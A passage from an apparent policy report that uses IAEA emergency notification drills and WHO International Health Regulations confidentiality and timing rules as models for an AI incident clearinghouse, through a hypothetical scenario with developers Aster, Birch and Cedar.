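The staged schedule depends on everyone reading notices within a day, and the nuclear system shows how much work it takes to ensure that. At the 2001 meeting, officials were concerned about how some national contact points had performed in communication tests, and they found several errors in the contact list.

The IAEA now runs regular drills. The simplest, as the agency describes it, confirms the details of contact points and tests whether they can respond to an alert within a set time, at any hour. The IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025) reports 13 exercises in the year to June 2025, including a 36-hour simulated emergency at a Romanian power plant. Members shared information about 35 real events through the system in the same period.

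Even so, contact can fail in an emergency. During the military operations in Iran in March 2026, the IAEA (2026) reported that its emergency centre was trying to reach the Iranian nuclear regulator "with no response so far". Drills can't guarantee an answer in a war, but they can reveal an outdated telephone number. Aster's group could send practice notices every few months and tell all members which of them answered on time. Birch would then have evidence that Cedar reads its notices.

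### A health agency that may have to hold a warning back

The World Health Organization (WHO) has firmer deadlines for receiving warnings but less freedom to pass them on. Countries must assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours, according to PAHO (2023), WHO's regional office for the Americas. They must notify WHO if an event meets at least two of four criteria: it seriously affects public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it carries a significant risk of international spread, and it carries a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) require this notification within 24 hours of the assessment.

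WHO must send all countries, in confidence, the information they need to respond to a health risk. For events that a government has itself notified, however, WHO generally may not inform other countries without that government's agreement until at least one of these conditions holds:

- WHO has determined that the event is an international public health emergency.
- WHO has confirmed international spread.
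- Control measures are unlikely to work, or the country lacks the capacity to carry them out.
- The likely movement of affected people or goods calls for immediate international controls.

This changes what a country can infer from hearing nothing. Under the nuclear treaty, silence from the hub should mean the hub has received no notice. Under the health rules, silence may also mean WHO has a notice and is waiting. Notifying WHO therefore does not inform the other members at the same time, so the country that reports cannot assume its neighbours are preparing.

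A plausible reason for the restriction is that a government may prefer not to report at all if it expects other countries to ban its exports the same day. The restriction does not cover news reports and other unofficial sources. WHO must ask the government concerned to verify these, and the government has 24 hours to reply, but WHO has more freedom to share this information. A country that reports an outbreak itself therefore keeps more control over the information than one that waits for somebody else to notice. An AI clearinghouse could copy this by giving developers a few days' confidentiality for findings they report themselves and none for problems an outside evaluator discovers. Unlike WHO's conditions, a fixed number of days would let every member know how old a withheld warning could be.

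Governments have since pushed WHO towards sharing more. In June 2024 they adopted amendments, set out in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), under which WHO "should" tell other countries what it knows when a government refuses its offer to work together on a serious risk. The earlier wording was "may". According to WHO, the amended text has been current since 19 September 2025. The conditions under which WHO holds back a government's own notice remain largely the same.

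The regulations handle disputes better than they handle warnings. If WHO's Director-General and a government cannot agree within 48 hours on whether an event is an international emergency, the decision moves to a formal procedure, so neither side can prolong the talks indefinitely. A similar rule would suit Cedar's objection, since repeating the test in the example also takes two days.

A hub with the nuclear agency's duty could forward Aster's notice on day 0 and keep exposure at 6 model-days. If Aster took the full 72 hours that the health regulations allow, and the hub forwarded the notice immediately, Birch and Cedar would suspend on day 5 and exposure would double to 12 model-days. If the hub also had to wait for the equivalent of confirmed international spread, Birch and Cedar might not be told until after someone had attacked a water plant.
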